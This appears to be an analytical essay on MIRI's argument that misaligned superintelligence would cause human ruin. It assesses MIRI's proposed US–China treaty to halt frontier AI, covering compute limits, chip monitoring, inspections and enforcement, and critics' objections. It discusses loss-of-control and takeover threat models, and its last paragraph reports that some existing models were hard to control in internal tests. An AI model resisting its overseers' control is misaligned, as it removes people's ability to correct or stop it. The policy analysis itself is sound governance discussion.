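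The case for ruin is conjunctive here, since the conclusion depends on all five premises. Bensinger called the first three "strong defaults" and recognized that a critic could accept each of them but doubt that they are strong enough together. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, and there is a 90% chance of no breakthrough, the argument gives ruin a probability of only 0.9⁴, or 66%. To get above 90%, the four probabilities must average about 97.4%. Like Carlsmith's product, the result is a lower bound on the probability of ruin.

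Survival has become partly disjunctive, because a breakthrough in either alignment or coordination might prevent ruin, though Bensinger warned that neither would necessarily be enough. A coordination breakthrough affects only the premise about what developers build, not what a dangerous AI would want.

In the ten "basic reasons" that MIRI published the same year, Bensinger still called disaster disjunctive, but he did not consider this argument conclusive. He pointed out that NASA launches most of its rockets successfully, although many things have to go right at once. He also wrote that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away, a view that makes delay very valuable.

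In early 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive of MIRI, announced that the institute thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. But the release of ChatGPT had made many people more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI (2024) then said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that "nothing less than this" would prevent disaster.

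Yudkowsky and Soares took the same position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms separates three claims in the book: superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, people may plausibly build it that way, and they should stop until they have better methods. Yudkowsky and Soares call only the title claim "an easy call". In *The Problem*, MIRI likewise argues that it makes no difference whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship builds the system.

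A conditional claim of this kind is about how dangerous the technology would be if someone built it, not whether anyone will, so it leaves the overall chance of ruin open. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone 95% of the time, and that there is a 40% chance of a halt that prevents it from being built. Their overall estimate of ruin is then 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%.

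It also makes the case for stopping depend less on extreme confidence. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) repeated that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely result is that everyone dies. He added that a weaker view had become mainstream among AI researchers, that the chance of extinction is 10% or more if companies rush. Many people would want to stop development if the risk were 10%.

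A month later Soares put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at over 50%, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026). This does not show that he has retreated from his 2022 figure of 90%, because that figure covered a lifetime and included permanent loss of control, and "over 50%" does not rule out a much higher number. He said of the catastrophe, "I don't think it's inevitable," and he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI while allowing narrower work, such as cancer research, to continue.

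### What happens to the fifteen conditions

MIRI wants the halt to last only until someone has solved the alignment problem, so most of the 2022 conditions apply again when AI development resumes.

| On the 2022 list | While the halt lasts | When people build AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for using AGI, a leading organisation that accepts it, and enough time | Drops out | Easier, if rivals are still under joint control |
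| Governments do not get in the way | Governments must act, together and for years | They must also judge when to restart |
| Technical alignment | Must make progress, with no close deadline | Must be finished |
| An organisation that cares, judges solutions well and notices danger signs | Matters mainly for inspectors and regulators | Comes back in full |
| No splits or leaks | Still matters, because leaked methods could help someone cheat | Matters less if no rival can use them |

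A halt would help technical work most. A 30-year halt would give enough time for even the 25-year pieces of research in Soares's toy model.

Halting AI development would place the greatest new burden on governments. Soares had asked only that they let somebody else save the world, but a halt would require them to do much of that work themselves.

### Is a halt one condition?

Halting AI development would require at least six separate things to go right. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, sets out what a halt would involve in a draft treaty built around a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty has fifteen articles, the same as the number of conditions on Soares's list, though several articles only set out procedures.

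**The major powers agree.** MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the two countries would initially form an Executive Council that acts only by unanimous consent, so either could block a decision. Other states would join later.

**They control the chips.** Software is hard to monitor, but chips are easier because Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML produces. States would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. A cluster of that size cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory has.

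The treaty also limits how much computing a developer may use to train a model. Developers must report any run above 10²² operations. They may not use more than 10²⁴ to train a new model or more than 10²³ to train an existing one further. The largest permitted cluster, 16 H100s, would do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second if each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴. If hidden, such a cluster would pass the reporting limit in 18 days and the limit on further training in about six months, but it would need five years to reach 10²⁴. Cheaters could therefore improve an existing model much faster than they could train a new one, so the treaty also has to keep existing models away from them.

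**They can check on each other.** On-site inspectors from both countries would have to approve each reported run. States could demand inspections at short notice, whistleblowers would have protected channels, and both governments would keep using their own spies. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared this to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union checked that nuclear weapons had been removed instead of taking each other's word for it.

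**They restrict research.** A limit on computing becomes less effective as people learn to build equally capable AI with less of it. Suppose better methods triple what each operation can achieve every year. After three years, a permitted training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ did at the start. GPT-4 was the first model whose training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The draft therefore bans or controls research that greatly cuts the computing needed for general AI, as well as work on more efficient AI chips. These restrictions may be the hardest part to verify, because someone can record a dangerous idea in a notebook.

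**They enforce the rules, including on outsiders.** Penalties range from trade restrictions and visa bans to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, narrow military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI argues that states afraid of such a facility might attack it even without a treaty, and that the treaty gives them other options to try first. That is plausible for a small country with one illegal data centre, but it would be much less reassuring if the accused were China or the United States.

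**The halt must last.** MIRI's governance team wrote in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that restarting AI development safely might take decades of research. If a halt has a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. For a 90% chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.35%. The draft agreement lets a state leave on 12 months' notice, during which the other states may try to make sure it cannot go on to build superintelligence. A halt that collapsed after ten years would still give researchers ten extra years, so this condition can be partly met.

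If each of these six things were independently 80% likely, all six would happen 26% of the time, or 53% of the time if each were 90% likely. Neither figure is very reliable, because the six things have an obvious common cause and so are not independent. Governments that believed superintelligence would kill their own citizens would find money for inspectors and put up with intrusive checks. But the chance of a halt cannot exceed the chance that the United States and China both agree to one, however well the rest of the treaty works.

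### Soares's standard, applied to the halt

In 2022 Soares criticized other researchers' alignment plans for failing to address the hard parts of the problem, and called it wishful thinking to rely on governments after a warning shot. The halt that MIRI proposes would not solve alignment and would need even more from governments, so by his own standard MIRI has a great deal to explain about its plan.

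MIRI admits much of this. Its governance team lists "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist. In a 2024 discussion of MIRI's strategy, a staff member called its policy proposals "an incredible longshot".

Its main defence is that the alternatives are worse. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the team compares four futures and rates their dangers.

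| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Lock-in" here means that harmful values or conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship.

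MIRI now argues against a rival plan, an American AI race, largely by reusing the old argument that many things must all go right. The government would have to keep its lead, keep AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building misaligned systems, turn its advantage in AI into a decisive one over other states, and avoid a seizure of power at home.

The comparison is biased toward a halt, though, because the low ratings seem to describe a halt that is already in place, while the difficulty of getting there is listed separately as a drawback. A fair comparison would multiply the benefits of a halt by the chance of achieving one, and include what happens if the attempt fails. A halt could still be the better plan, since an unlikely plan is worth pursuing if every other plan is less likely to work. Someone who puts the chance of survival without a halt below 10% can favor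 pursuing one without thinking it probable.

On political will, MIRI's summary answers that many policies lack it "right up until" they suddenly have it. A crisis, a near miss, public pressure or better-informed officials could change things quickly. This is true of policies that succeeded, but many others never found support. MIRI's staged plan is more persuasive. The two countries would begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking their own chips. They would then open secure channels between officials and warn each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them.

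There were some signs of movement toward a halt in 2026. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentions an opinion piece in The Hill that urged the US government to lead a global halt. In October MIRI updated a memo collecting statements by Chinese officials and prominent figures, which it takes as evidence that China has been willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. Discussing governance is a much smaller commitment than admitting American inspectors to Chinese data centres. The company leaders who backed a slowdown in September had not endorsed anything as strict as the draft.

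### How would a halt end?

MIRI argues in *The Problem* that even a well-funded crash programme would fail to solve alignment, largely for organisational reasons. Few experts can recognise a solution that would not kill us, and the programme would have to pick them out from people with strong incentives to exaggerate the merits of their own proposals. It would also need leaders willing to reject every proposal if necessary.

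Whoever decides to end the halt would face the same difficulty. Some critics complain that the draft has no exit plan. A defender replied that it creates an international body that can change the rules. Under the draft, that body can adjust thresholds, but the United States and China must both approve any fundamental change. The draft therefore specifies who decides, but not how they would know that a proposed alignment method works. Two governments, rather than a company, would have to meet Soares's condition that a bureaucracy can tell real solutions from fake ones.

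A halt would at least give researchers more time to solve alignment. A company that doubts its alignment method may have little time to improve it because a rival is only a few months behind, while the members of a working treaty could wait another five years. MIRI thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. Its staff have also suggested that a shorter delay might be enough to develop ways of making people more intelligent, and that these people could then solve alignment faster. That plan would require another difficult technology to succeed, though people could test it gradually.

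### Halting and partial measures

Bentham's Bulldog, who put the chance of extinction from misalignment at 2.6%, thought the book left readers with the wrong plan: "just try to ban it, everything else is futile". He wanted more alignment research and many other ways of reducing the risk. A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter argued that the benefit of a pause comes from using the time for something, and asked why an institute calling for one would not fund the research. Someone replied that MIRI still sponsored some.

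Harms replied to Bentham's Bulldog that he works on alignment at MIRI, and that the institute's greatest hope is for a ban to give alignment research time to catch up. He thinks the two disagree mainly about whether present efforts are enough or the world has to "brake hard" first.

A small calculation supports his view of how the two fit together. Suppose alignment research has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, and that doubling the effort raises that chance to 4%.

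| Time available | At 2% a year | At 4% a year | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 6% | 12% | 6 points |
| 20 years | 33% | 56% | 23 points |

Extra research is worth about four times as much when there are 20 years to use it, and extra time is worth more when more people are working. People who believe in a halt therefore have a reason to fund alignment research now. The draft treaty partly allows for this, because its inspectors could authorise specialised training runs for safety, but it would still prevent researchers from freely training new frontier models to experiment on.

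MIRI's claim that only a worldwide shutdown will suffice is harder to defend. It follows if AI passes quickly from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In a discussion of MIRI's statement *The Problem*, a critic objected that three years with near-human AGI would make it much more complicated to say whether AI would take over. Bensinger had already argued that AI staying near human level long enough for people to adapt is itself a conjunctive outcome. But people could also learn from systems that improve gradually throughout those years. In that case, company safeguards, audits and better monitoring might each prevent some disasters, as Christiano expected, even without a halt.

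The early stages of MIRI's own route are also partial measures. Tracking chips and warning a rival about training runs would immediately reduce some risks and make a later halt easier to verify. *The Problem* makes a similar case for an "off switch", the machinery for shutting down frontier AI. Governments could also use it in smaller emergencies, such as AI systems flooding the internet with traffic, so they could want it without accepting MIRI's estimate of the danger.

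Waiting for the later stages could make a halt less effective. In the version published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues judged that the treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence "if implemented today", but that advances in AI could weaken it. Companies would also keep their existing models under a limit on training. Some of those models were hard to control in internal tests in 2026, so the later a halt begins, the more it depends on safeguards for existing systems.
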